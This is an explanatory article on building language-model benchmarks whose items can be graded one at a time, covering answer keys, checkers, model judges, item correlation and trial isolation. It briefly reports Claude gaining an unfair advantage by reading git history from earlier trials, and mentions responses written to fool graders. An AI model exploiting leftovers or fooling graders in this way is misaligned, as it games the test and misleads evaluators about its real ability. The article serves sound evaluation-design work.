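# Designing benchmark tasks that can be graded one at a time: answer keys, automatic checkers, unit tests and the cost of ambiguity

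## What it means to grade an answer on its own

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of problems given to several AI systems under the same rules so that their results can be compared. Language models are the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. They read and produce text, and many now also run commands, edit files and operate websites. Benchmark problems range from multiple-choice questions on school subjects to broken software to repair and legal memos to draft. The marking varies just as much. Some problems can be marked by a program that compares a letter with a stored letter, while others need a panel of experts to read several pages and debate the mark. Problems that a program can mark are cheaper to mark and their results are easier to trust, so much of benchmark design involves making problems easier to mark this way without making them worse tests.

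### The working vocabulary

In *My benchmark for large language models*, Carlini (2024) released nearly 100 tests taken from real conversations with chatbots. In one of the simplest, a model has to write a Python program that prints "hello world".

That request, together with any files it needs and the method for grading it, is one *item*. (Many sources say "task" or "test case".) A *trial* is one attempt by one system at one item, so a model given the hello-world request three times makes three trials. Evaluators repeat trials because the same model can respond differently to the same words. The *grader* is the program, model or person that turns a response into a score. For hello world, Carlini's grader is a program that runs the model's code and searches the output for the string "hello world". An *answer key* is the stored correct answer that a grader compares with the response. Another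 of Carlini's items asks for the special method name behind Python's ~ operator, and its key lists `__inv__` and `__invert__`, either of which counts as correct. A system's *score* on a whole benchmark is usually the share of items it passes, so a system that passes 60 of 100 items scores 60%.

A *closed* item allows only a limited set of answers, such as four lettered options. An *open-ended* item has many acceptable answers, which can differ in wording or structure. Even printing "hello world" is open-ended, because many Python programs print the same greeting.

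Graders make two kinds of error. A *false rejection* occurs when the grader marks a correct response wrong. For example, a literal search for "hello world" would reject a program that prints "Hello, world!" because of the comma. A *false acceptance* occurs when the grader marks an incorrect or incomplete response right. The same search would accept a program that prints "I cannot write hello world". Graders in serious use make both errors. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes a grader that penalised the answer 96.12 because it expected 96.124991. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on automatic graders, reports one that accepted any answer off by one when the correct number was 10,000 or larger.

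False rejections and false acceptances do different damage. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026), which calls them over-rejection and over-acceptance, argues that false acceptances inflate the scores of deficient systems, while false rejections can lower scores but never reward a failure. This argument rests on reasoning, not measurement, but it explains why a designer needs more than a single accuracy figure for a grader, since that figure doesn't separate the two errors.

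### Four separations

Grading an answer on its own means that the grade depends only on the answer, the item and a stated standard. The grade would stay the same if the system had answered other items differently, if other systems had done better or worse, if earlier trials had gone differently, or if another competent grader had applied the same standard. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

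In exams written for people, one answer often depends on another. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of methods for grading law exams, describes a case where the answer to question A determines whether question B arises. A candidate who gets A wrong carries the mistake into B, and German examination law forbids counting the same error twice, so the examiner has to grade B in light of the answer to A. Benchmark designers can avoid this by giving each item everything the solver needs, but items can still be linked in subtler ways. For example, when several questions share one passage, a system that misreads the passage misses them all.

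Grading on a curve makes each system's grade depend on how the others did. Leaderboards do the same when they compare two systems' answers side by side and compute ratings like those of chess players. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for translation between Japanese and English, notes that these ratings drift as new models join the pool, so a 1200 today may not equal a 1200 from six months ago.

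Trials that run on the same computer can affect one another's results. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the git history (the log of changes to the code) from previous trials. Leftover files can also lower a score, and a shortage of memory can make several trials fail at once for reasons unrelated to the model. The guide recommends a clean environment for every trial.

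Separating the grade from the grader is the hardest, because even experts grade the same answer differently. Nagl recounts a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of a single professor's grades was .58, against .96 for the average of all 17 (1 would be perfect). In a more recent German exercise, 15 or 16 correctors graded each of 15 mock-exam scripts, and the highest and lowest grades for a script differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale with a maximum of 18.

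Language models can do much better than this when they have a standard to grade against. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six configurations of two models answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations, and then had the same six grade all the answers. Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, while differences between the graders explained only 0.2%. Lin also removed parts of the grading standard for twelve of the questions. Removing the detailed criteria but keeping the official answer had no measurable effect. Removing the official answer as well made the marks more generous and reduced agreement between graders from 0.888 to 0.628, on a scale where 1 means that the graders are interchangeable.

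Lin had no human grades for comparison, so an error shared by all the models would have gone unnoticed. The experiment did check both ends of the scale. Blank sheets earned zero every time, and the official answers earned 99% of full marks on average. The German correctors are a reason for caution about the wider lesson, because they also had a model solution and still disagreed by a third of the scale. This is probably because a law essay can take several defensible routes and a model solution describes only one. They had no point scheme, however, and in another German mock exam that Nagl cites, the spread between correctors was 5.25 points without such a scheme and 2.94 with one. A shared standard makes graders agree more closely to the extent that it covers the answers people actually write.

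### What designers gain

Anyone can recompute a grade that depends on nothing outside the item. A team can rerun the whole benchmark after each change to its model without reconvening a panel or retesting every rival model. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the American standards agency, describes automatically graded benchmarks as particularly useful where time, expertise or resources are short.

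Scores also stay comparable over time, but only while the grading standard doesn't change. For this reason, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government-backed bodies, asks evaluators in its guide *Best Practice* (2026) to use the same scoring criteria and graders for every model they compare. Failures can also be traced to specific items, unlike with a rating built from thousands of comparisons between rival models. If a new version of a model loses three points, its developers can list the items that went from pass to fail, read what the model did on each, and decide whether the model or the grader was at fault.

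Wei, in *Successful language model evals*, made the practical case from experience, having built two benchmarks that major laboratories adopted. Wei calls a benchmark successful if breakthrough papers use it and the research community trusts it. Most of the unsuccessful ones, on this account, make at least one of seven mistakes:

- too few items, with 1,000 as a sensible minimum
- too many errors in the items
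- a design too complicated to understand
- too much work to run
- a task that researchers do not care about
- incorrect grading
- a ceiling that models reach too quickly

Several of these complaints are about grading. Wei could not think of a great benchmark without a single-number result. BIG-Bench, a very large collection that Wei admired, mixed two scoring methods that needed different infrastructure and took a long time to run, and Wei believes it lost its audience as a result. Grading should also be "extremely correct", because a researcher who looks up why a model lost a mark, and disagrees, will quickly dismiss the benchmark. Wei dismissed Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with stored answers, because once GPT-4 became good enough, a mismatch between its answer and the key more often meant that the key was wrong.

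Wei judges benchmarks by how widely they are adopted, but a convenient, popular benchmark may still be a poor guide to what people want from a model. The International Network warns of a pull towards abilities that a machine can easily score. When Wei wrote, the popular benchmarks all relied on multiple choice, checking a number or running unit tests, which are small programs that check whether software behaves as it should. Newer ones often mix methods. *FrontierScience* (2026) has one set of science problems that a grader can settle with a number, an expression or a loose text match, and another of research problems, each graded against its own ten-point list of pass-or-fail conditions. The paper's stated reason is that problems with easily verified answers are often less open-ended.

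### The Key Problem

Suppose an item asks why a bridge closed, and the answer key reads "ice on the roadway". The answer "The road surface had frozen" is correct but shares hardly a word with the key, while "There was no ice on the roadway" contains the whole key and is wrong. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, call this the Key Problem. The same idea can be worded in many ways, and evaluators would like to check automatically whether two wordings mean the same thing, but the best automatic tools for this are "the very models we are seeking to evaluate".

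*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) defines grading as deciding whether a response *R* belongs to *A*(*Q*), the set of all correct answers to a question *Q*. If the set has one member, a program can grade the response by comparing two strings. In mathematics the set may be infinite, since 1/2, 0.5 and 2/4 all name the same number, but a program can often use the rules of algebra to establish that two expressions are equal. In ordinary language the set is large, no rules generate it, and nobody can write it out.

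Even graders that follow fixed rules make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* cites an audit of 226,000 responses that automatic graders had rejected, which found that 38.5% were correct. Differences in language, formatting or notation explained most of the errors. The paper also describes a test in which four configurations of rule-based checkers graded the same rewritten answers, all certified as equivalent to the originals. The strictest accepted 53.8% and the most lenient 95.2%. A model's score could therefore change substantially with a checker setting that few readers of the score would see.

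Biderman and colleagues describe three approaches to the Key Problem. The first is to limit the possible answers so that a program can check them. Frederick J. Kelly introduced the multiple-choice question in 1916 as a quick and objective replacement for essay grading, but later warned that such tests reduced learning to finding shortcuts. Choosing an answer is also a different task from producing one. The second approach is to use an automated measure of how close a response comes to the correct answer. Counting shared words handles the frozen bridge example badly, and asking a language model adds the model's own errors to the score. The third is to pay people to grade the responses, but they are slow and expensive, and they have their own biases on complex questions.

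The second of these options has improved since 2024. Chandak and colleagues gave language models the question, the response and the stored answer, and asked only whether the response matched. On a set of hard mathematics problems, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 for agreement with a trusted rule-based grader, where 1 is perfect. A model hundreds of times larger scored 0.98 with the stored answer and 0.72 when it had to judge correctness without it. On general-knowledge and science questions, recent models agreed with human graders about as well as two humans agreed with each other.

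These results cover only questions with a single correct answer, however many ways there are to phrase it. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of their original multiple-choice questions because, without the options, they were too vague or had several right answers. The Key Problem has therefore shrunk for items where one stored answer captures the right idea, but it remains for items such as translations, summaries and legal arguments, where two good responses may differ in content.

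### Code, models and people as graders

The three responses correspond to three families of grader, which Anthropic compares in its guide. The costs and most of the strengths in the table come from Anthropic. The entry on how model graders typically fail comes from Chandak and colleagues, who found that when strong models graded without a key, over 80% of their errors were false acceptances. The entries on human disagreement and bias come from Nagl.

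| Grader | Cost | Consistency | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Low, and fast | Reproducible | Rejects a valid answer in a form its author did not expect |
| Model | Higher than code, but scales to many responses | Can vary between runs; needs checking against human experts | Without a key, accepts a plausible wrong answer |
| Person | High, and slow | Experts can differ widely on long answers | Length, handwriting or a grade already on the page sways the mark |

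Anthropic advises designers to grade with code where possible, models where necessary, and people sparingly, mainly to check the other two. Whichever grader they choose, designers still have to write items on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict.

One item may need more than one family of grader. Carlini also asks models for a C program that draws an American flag. Code compiles and runs the program, a second language model looks at the resulting image and names the flag, and code then searches its answer for "United States" or "USA". Nobody has to specify where each stripe goes, so any program that draws the flag can pass. But a flag with eleven stripes might well pass too, and a perfect flag fails if the second model misreads the image.

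## Keeping items, systems and trials independent

Part (a) of a chemistry problem might ask for the structure of a compound, part (b) for the product when it reacts with an acid, and part (c) for the yield. A system that draws the wrong structure in (a) will probably get (b) and (c) wrong too, even if it understands reactions and yields. If each part counts as an item, the benchmark records three failures for one mistake.

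### Chained questions

Designers can repair a chain by supplying the correct result of (a) before asking (b), or by scoring the whole chain as one item.

*SciCode* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark of 80 research programming problems, which scientists split into 338 subproblems. The model writes one Python function per subproblem, and later functions build on earlier ones. Evaluators can give the model reference solutions to the earlier steps, so that its earlier mistakes don't affect later steps, or make it continue from its own code. They can score each subproblem separately, or count a main problem as solved only when every function and the combined program are correct. Tian and colleagues considered the setting closest to real use to be the one where the model continues from its own code without background notes. In that setting, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at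 the time, solved 26.0% of the subproblems but only 4.6% of the main problems.

Much of a gap like this arises because the success rates of the steps multiply. A system that gets each of five steps right 90% of the time, independently, completes the chain only 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

All-or-nothing scoring also multiplies the benchmark's own faults. In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) audited SciCode's test problems and found faults that reject correct solutions in 54% of the subproblems, affecting 91% of the main problems. After the corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 58.2% to 98.3% on subproblems and from 23.4% to 92.2% on main problems. In the setup they describe, later steps can call reference code for the earlier ones, but one bad test still fails the whole problem if the chain counts as a single item.

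Giving a system the correct earlier results can raise its score. Guo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *ChemArgus*, put the same chemistry subquestions to nine models in three ways. Claude Opus 5, working from the original images, earned 53.8% of the points when it saw the whole problem at once. It earned 59.4% when the subquestions came one at a time and it kept its own earlier answers, and 64.9% when each subquestion came alone with the official answer to the one before.

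The last of these differences, 5.5 points, was the largest of its kind in the 25 runs that Guo and colleagues report, and one run showed no difference. So inherited mistakes lowered these models' scores less than one might expect. Partial credit is probably one reason, since a sound method can earn points even when it starts from a wrong structure. The comparison is also imperfect, because a model that answers each subquestion in isolation loses the earlier conversation as well as its earlier mistakes.

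Supplying the correct results of earlier steps gives the designer more items and shows which step a system can't do. But the benchmark then no longer tests whether the system can complete the whole chain using its own results, and the supplied answers can help in unintended ways. Tian and colleagues found that models generally did better on later steps when they could see more reference solutions, which also served as worked examples. Scoring the chain as one item keeps the task realistic but leaves SciCode with 80 items instead of 338. Separate criteria within the item can recover some of the lost detail.

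### The rule in educational testing

Writers of school exams have long had a rule that items should be independent of each other. Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez (2002), in *A Review of Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines for Classroom Assessment*, checked 31 guidelines against 27 textbooks on educational testing and 27 research studies and reviews. The University of New Mexico's summary, *Rules for Multiple-Choice Items*, includes this rule among the 31. A list of guidelines from Haladyna and Downing, *Multiple Choice Item Writing Guidelines*, also warns, "Avoid cuing one item with another". For example, a question that begins "Canberra, the capital of Australia, lies in..." gives away the answer to an earlier question about Australia's capital.

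This kind of cue is easy to prevent with language models. An evaluator can give the model each item in a new conversation, so it never sees one question while answering another, whereas students have the whole exam in front of them.

A new conversation doesn't remove every link between items, however. Test theory has a stricter standard called *local independence*. Two items are locally independent if, among test-takers of equal ability, those who pass one are no more or less likely to pass the other. Suppose that 60% of equally able readers pass each of two questions. If the questions are locally independent, 36% should pass both (0.6 × 0.6). If both questions are about a passage on whaling, the share who pass both may be 48%. Neither question hints at the other's answer, but both partly measure whether a reader happens to know about whaling.

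Test developers call a group of items built around shared material, such as five questions about one passage, a *testlet*. To avoid treating the items as unrelated pieces of evidence, they can add up the marks and treat the total as one larger item, much as a benchmark designer can with a chain. Or they can keep the items separate and use a statistical model that allows for the link.

### What shared sources cost

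A score depends partly on which items the designer chose. The *standard error* estimates how much the score would typically vary across sets of the same kind. For 500 unrelated items and an accuracy of 60%, it is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points.

Items that share a passage, a template or a code repository raise this figure. Suppose that the items come in groups of *m*, and that *r* is the correlation between the scores of two items in the same group. At *r* = 0, passing one item says nothing about the others, and at *r* = 1 the whole group passes or fails together. If each item's score has variance *v*, the total for *m* unrelated items has variance *mv*. Correlation adds *rv* for each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs, which brings the variance to *mv* × [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]. The factor in brackets is the *design effect*, a standard tool of survey sampling:

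design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

With 500 items in groups of five and a correlation of 0.3 within groups, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of that, about 1.48, and rises from 2.2 points to 3.2. The 500 items give about as much precision as 227 unrelated ones (500 / 2.2), and the 95% interval widens from about ±4.3 points to ±6.4.

Real groups vary in size, so Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends *clustered standard errors*, which come directly from the item scores:

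(clustered SE)² = (ordinary SE)² + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*sⱼ* − *s̄*)

Here *n* is the number of items, *sᵢ* is the score on item *i*, and *s̄* is the average score. The sum runs over every ordered pair of different items in the same group. When two items in a group both score above average, or both below it, their product is positive and the standard error grows. Miller compared the two calculations on real results from Anthropic's models:

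| Benchmark | Items | Groups | Ordinary SE (points) | Clustered SE (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems, each in ten languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

Putting these ratios into the design-effect formula gives a rough correlation of 0.5 for DROP, 0.3 for MGSM and 0.1 for RACE-H. The two reading benchmarks, DROP and RACE-H, differ widely, so a designer can't assume a standard penalty for shared passages. DROP also has about 16 questions per passage, compared with three or four in RACE-H.

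Ignoring groups of related questions can make a model's lead seem more certain than it is. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,180 questions about industrial maintenance, generated from 118 expert rules. Treating the rule as the unit of analysis made the 95% intervals 3.2 times as wide. The gap between the top two models was not statistically significant even when every question counted separately (*p* = 0.15), and the *p*-value rose to 0.51 when the analysis was done by rule.

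*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each school problem from a template. The model's results on variants of the same template had a correlation of 0.74. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. With only ten templates, a ten-point difference between two models could easily be noise.

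Code repositories were much less uniform. Qiu examined the results of 129 systems on SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 software repairs from 12 Python repositories. The median correlation within a repository was only 0.034. Even so, drawing 40 repairs from just two repositories gave only about as much precision as drawing 26 at random from the whole benchmark.

A small correlation can still matter when the groups are large. The 12 repositories average about 42 items each, so even a correlation of 0.034 gives a design effect of about 2.4. This design effect applies if the score is meant to describe Python projects in general, not just these 12.

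Statistical corrections work badly when there are few groups. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that the usual intervals fail on small benchmarks with grouped questions, even after correcting for clustering. Qiu calculated 95% intervals by resampling whole groups from the evaluated items. These intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates and 53% of the time with two repositories. With one repository they never did, because a single repository gives no information about how repositories differ. Qiu instead estimates the correlation between items in the same group from earlier results. Using ten earlier SWE-bench submissions, this method predicted the increase in spread for a typical new submission to within 3%, as long as the items came from at least two repositories.

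Designers do better to avoid the problem when choosing items. Qiu recommends covering as many sources as possible. Doubling the number of problems per template from five to ten reduces the spread by only about 2% at GSM-Symbolic's correlation of 0.74. A designer with time to write more items should therefore usually look for new sources.

### Scoring one response or comparing two

The number of items that a system passes stays the same when a stronger rival appears, but a win rate depends on the opponent.

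The usual way to turn pairwise comparisons into ratings is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each system *i* a strength θ*ᵢ* and sets the probability that system *i* beats system *j* at

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ*ᵢ* − θ*ⱼ*))

If systems A and C both have strength 1.1 and system B has strength 0, A beats B in 75% of comparisons, since 1 / (1 + e^−1.1) is 0.75. A wins only 50% against C because their strengths are equal. A's responses may be identical in both contests, so a report that A "wins 75% of the time" means little to a reader who doesn't know the opponent.

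The strength estimates account for which systems played each other, but the formula uses only the differences between strengths, so adding ten to every system's strength would leave every predicted result the same. A rating of 1.1 is meaningful only relative to the other systems in the pool, and it doesn't measure whether any of them did the job properly.

Pairwise comparison still has advantages. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) summarises earlier research in which model judges agreed better with humans when comparing two responses, because each response gave the judge a reference point for the other. Comparison can also separate two responses that would both pass, or both fail, an absolute standard. People can often choose between two poems or summaries even when nobody could write down what a good one must contain.

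One drawback of comparing systems in pairs is the number of judgments required. Scoring 20 systems on an item takes 20 judgments, but comparing every pair takes 190. Because many judges favour whichever response comes first, evaluators often run each pair in both orders, which doubles the total to 380.

Model judges can also give different verdicts when they compare the same responses again. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two older OpenAI models compare the same pairs of responses 50 times on each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict. The judges picked winners even though their separate scores for the two sets of responses, on a ten-point scale, differed by an average of only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. On average, a majority vote needed 11 repetitions to have a 95% chance of matching the result of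 all 50.

Yagubyan deliberately chose responses of similar quality, so this was a severe test. Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that inconsistency on close pairs does little harm to a ranking. The Bradley–Terry model predicts nearly even odds when two strengths are almost equal, and errors on such pairs tend to average out. Brocai and Becker had six models compare school texts that humans had already rated. On one collection, when the two texts swapped places, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict for 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the quarter furthest apart. Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict for only 22% of all pairs, but its ranking matched the human one about as well as that of GPT-5.4-nano, which kept its verdict for 78%.

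This is reassuring for sorting a broad field of systems, but less so for deciding which of two nearly equal systems at the top of a leaderboard is better, since those are the close pairs. Brocai and Becker make this point too. They also tested educational texts, not the output of competing chatbots.

Errors that all push in one direction are more worrying because repetition doesn't average them out. When Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, added features that a judge favors but that are unrelated to quality, about 35% of pairwise preferences reversed, compared with 9% of judgments based on absolute scores. However, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* cites work in which single-response scoring was more vulnerable than pairwise comparison to responses written to fool the judge.

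Scoring each response alone is the better default for items with a clear standard, and designers can still compare systems closely. Miller recommends taking the difference between two systems' scores on each item, then calculating the standard error of those differences. Items that are hard for one system are usually hard for the other, and subtraction removes this shared difficulty. If two systems each have a standard error of 2.2 points and their item scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the gap falls from 3.1 points to 2.2. Evaluators need only the item-by-item results, so no judge has to compare the responses.

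### Clean starts for every trial

An item might ask an agent, a system that can take actions on a computer, to book the last room in a simulated hotel. If the agent books the room in the first trial and nobody resets the database, the second trial will fail because no room is left, even though the agent may have done nothing wrong.

Leftovers from earlier trials can also help a model, as the git history helped Claude in Anthropic's tests. If the model saves a working repair in one trial, it can look it up in a later one. The score then depends on the order of the trials and how many came before, and it partly reflects how well the model searches for old answers.

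To prevent this, an evaluator can prepare a snapshot of everything the item needs, including files, software versions and any database contents. Each trial starts from a new copy, which the evaluator deletes after grading. Any git history in the snapshot should stop before the real repair. Items that use live websites or shared accounts are harder to reset, so a simulated service is often safer.

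Trials run in separate copies of an environment can still run out of memory if they share a machine, so each trial should have a fixed memory allowance. Logging crashes separately from wrong answers also helps, as does deciding before the run which crashes justify another attempt. Rerunning only the failures that look suspicious will push the score up.

Even perfectly isolated trials of one item tend to end the same way, because the item is equally hard each time. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) measured this for coding agents that repeatedly attempted the same repository issues. The correlation between attempts at one issue was at least 0.71 in all four settings. With a correlation of 0.71, running 100 items five times each gives a design effect of 1 + 4 × 0.71 = 3.84. The 500 trials then provide about as much information as one trial on each of 130 items, so five times the computation yields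 only about 30% more information than running each of the 100 items once.

Miller advises averaging the trials of each item first, then calculating the standard error across items. Treating all 500 results as separate observations would make the score look far too precise. How much repetition helps depends on the system and the items. In Miller's theoretical example, the chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across items. Two trials per item then cut the variance of the score by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of trials can cut it by more than two thirds. With a correlation of 0.71, repetition could remove at most 29% of the variance.

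Repeated trials are the only way to measure how reliably a system solves a particular item, which matters for measures such as pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts. A team that can run 500 trials will get a more precise overall score by using 500 different items, if it has that many, than by repeating a smaller set.

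## Short answers compared with an answer key

Suppose an item asks for the length in metres of each piece when someone cuts a 7-metre rope into four equal pieces. The answer key is 1.75. A system shows its working and ends with "each piece is 1.750 m long, which makes 7 m for all 4". To grade this, a program has to find the final answer, convert it to a standard form and compare it with the key.

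Even the first of these steps, *extraction*, can go wrong. A grader that takes the last number in the response would compare 4 with 1.75. Designers therefore usually specify an answer format. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) told the models they tested to put the final answer in a box, using a standard typesetting command, so that the grader could find it.

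*Normalisation* then removes differences that don't matter, such as the unit and the extra zero in "1.750 m". Other common rules delete commas and ignore capital letters. But any such rule can remove something important. A rule that strips punctuation may turn −3 into 3, and one that strips units would treat "175 cm" as 175. Deleting the unit is safe here only because the question asks for metres.

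### Four ways to compare

*Exact match* accepts a response only if it is identical to the key after normalisation. This works well for letters and whole numbers but badly for names. In *Bathys*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) reviewed eight keys from BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions from OpenAI. Two keys misspelled a person's name, so exact match would have rejected the correct spelling. Storing alternative spellings helps, but only with the variants the designer thinks of.

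*Numerical tolerance* accepts any number close enough to the key, but deciding how close is difficult. CORE-Bench asks agents to rerun the code behind scientific papers and answer questions about the results. Anthropic reports that the benchmark's grader rejected 96.12 because the key was 96.124991..., a difference of about 0.005%.

CORE-Bench's developers had tried to allow for small differences. In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post, they explain that they ran each item three times and built a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of a new run 95% of the time. For three runs with average *x̄* and standard deviation *s*, the usual formula is

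*x̄* ± 4.30 × *s* × √(1 + 1/3), or about *x̄* ± 5*s*

If the runs give 96.0, 96.1 and 96.2, then *s* is 0.1 and the grader accepts anything from about 95.6 to 96.6. But some programs give exactly the same result every time, so *s* is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. The grader then rejects a correct answer that the agent has rounded, because the interval allows only for variation between runs. Setting a minimum tolerance or telling the agent how many decimal places to give would have prevented this error. Fixing this and other faults raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 78% to 95%.

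A tolerance can also be too loose. One part in 10,000 is strict for a measurement, but it accepts 20,001 when the correct count is 20,000.

*Symbolic equivalence* treats the response and the key as mathematical expressions. A typical checker subtracts one from the other and tries to simplify the result to zero, so it accepts (3 + √93)/6 when the key is 1/2 + √93/6. This can fail when equivalent expressions look very different. In one problem that Ballon and colleagues describe, the key was the sum of min(*n* + 1 − *i*, 2*i* − 1) for *i* from 1 to *n*, and GPT-5 answered *n*(*n* + 1)/3, rounded up. The two are equal for every *n*, but confirming this took two mathematicians, with help from several language models. A checker that only rearranges terms would probably reject GPT-5's answer.

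Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no algorithm can always decide whether an expression built from ordinary functions such as sine and absolute value equals zero, so no program can settle every case of this kind. Designers can often avoid the problem by asking for a number instead of a formula, such as the value at *n* = 50, which is 850 for both expressions.

Symbolic checkers can also accept answers they should reject. If an item asks for 37 × 43, the response "37 × 43" is equivalent to the key, so the instructions and the checker both have to require a single number.

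A *model judge* can also compare the response with the key. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) used one to grade answers to SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The judge marks a response correct if it contains the key and contradicts none of it, incorrect if it contradicts the key even tentatively, and "not attempted" otherwise. The researchers read 100 responses with each grade and disagreed with the judge on only two of the 300.

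Such judges can still grade inconsistently when a response adds harmless detail. To find difficult cases for *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) had the judge grade each response ten times, with its randomness turned up, and read the responses whose grades varied most. One question asked who governed the Indian state of Assam between two dates in 1949. The judge graded a response inconsistently when it named the right man but added the full dates of his term. Haas and colleagues rewrote the instructions so that the judge grades only the part of a response that answers the question. If a response lists several guesses without committing to one, the judge now treats it as not attempted.

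### Questions with one stable answer

Comparing a response with an answer key works only if the question has one right answer. Wei and colleagues therefore gave strict rules to the people who wrote SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" could be answered with at least "Chicago" or the name of a law firm, so the writer had to ask "which city" or "which company". Similarly, "when" had to become "what year" or "what date". The answer also had to stay the same over time, so a question about a television character's partner had to name the season. Writers had to link to a page that supported the answer, and at least one of four OpenAI models had to get the question wrong.

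A second person then answered each question without seeing the key. Wei and colleagues kept a question only if the two answers agreed and the sources came from at least two websites. As a final check, a third person answered 1,000 of the surviving questions, and the judge marked 56 of those answers wrong. Wei and colleagues examined all 56:

- 15 were correct answers that the judge had rejected
- 13 were incomplete answers or misreadings of a source
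- 28 revealed real faults in the questions or keys

The benchmark's estimated error rate was about 3%. One faulty question asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. In another case, reputable websites gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve.

This estimate could miss errors that all three people shared, because their answers would still agree. They could have relied on the same mistaken page, since Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions.

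Haas and colleagues found more problems when they cut SimpleQA down to 1,000 questions. Many questions were near-duplicates, including 119 about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. Removing these and balancing the topics left 1,218 questions. They then dropped 145 (12%) that were ambiguous or had conflicting sources.

The original estimate could still be right despite the gap between 3% and 12%. When Haas and colleagues chose between similar questions, they preferred ones that three leading models had all answered incorrectly. A wrong key makes every model look wrong, so selecting for difficulty probably selected for wrong keys too. Any designer who keeps only the items that models fail runs the same risk.

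Haas and colleagues also replaced a general rule about significant figures with a stated range for each numerical answer. Counts up to 50 must match exactly, most numbers up to 10,000 may be off by about 1%, and larger ones by about 5%. For example, when the key was 8,282 United Nations volunteers, the old judge rejected 8,333 and the new one accepted it. Rewriting the keys this way raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions.

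The wider ranges can let approximate answers pass as exact ones. One question calls for the *exact* number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, but its key allows any number in a range more than 200,000 wide. A system that has only a rough figure of about 2.1 million can pass by writing 2,100,000.

### Starting from the answer

SimpleQA's questions are hard because the facts are obscure, whereas BrowseComp's 1,266 questions require the solver to search for something without knowing its name. According to *LakeQA* (2026), each BrowseComp writer started with a known fact and added conditions until that fact seemed to be the only answer. The writer then checked that up to five simple searches did not reveal it and that leading models of the time failed. If another person could find the answer within ten minutes, the writer made the question harder.

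Chen, Yuan and colleagues use the same idea to generate training questions. One example gives the roles of three actors, and the solver must find when a film featuring all three came out. The actors are Tom Hardy, Gary Oldman and Michael Caine. Any two of them have made several films together, but all three appear only in *The Dark Knight Rises*, so the answer is 2012. A solver has to identify the actors and compare their careers, while someone who already has the answer can check it by looking at one cast list.

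That quick check proves that the film fits the clues, but ruling out every other film would require complete lists of all three actors' films. Such lists exist for famous actors, but nobody has a complete list of, say, people who attended a school founded in the 1940s.

Five clues that look very specific together can still fit an unintended answer. Suppose that a question could describe any of a million people, and that each clue independently fits 5% of them. The expected number of people who fit all five by chance is 1,000,000 × 0.05⁵, or about 0.3, so the probability of at least one unintended answer is about 27%.

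Chen, Yuan and colleagues reviewed eight BrowseComp keys and found a question that fitted two actors. It described the actor by date ranges for family events and for the founding of a school. The second actor fitted because "school" could include a professional acting studio.

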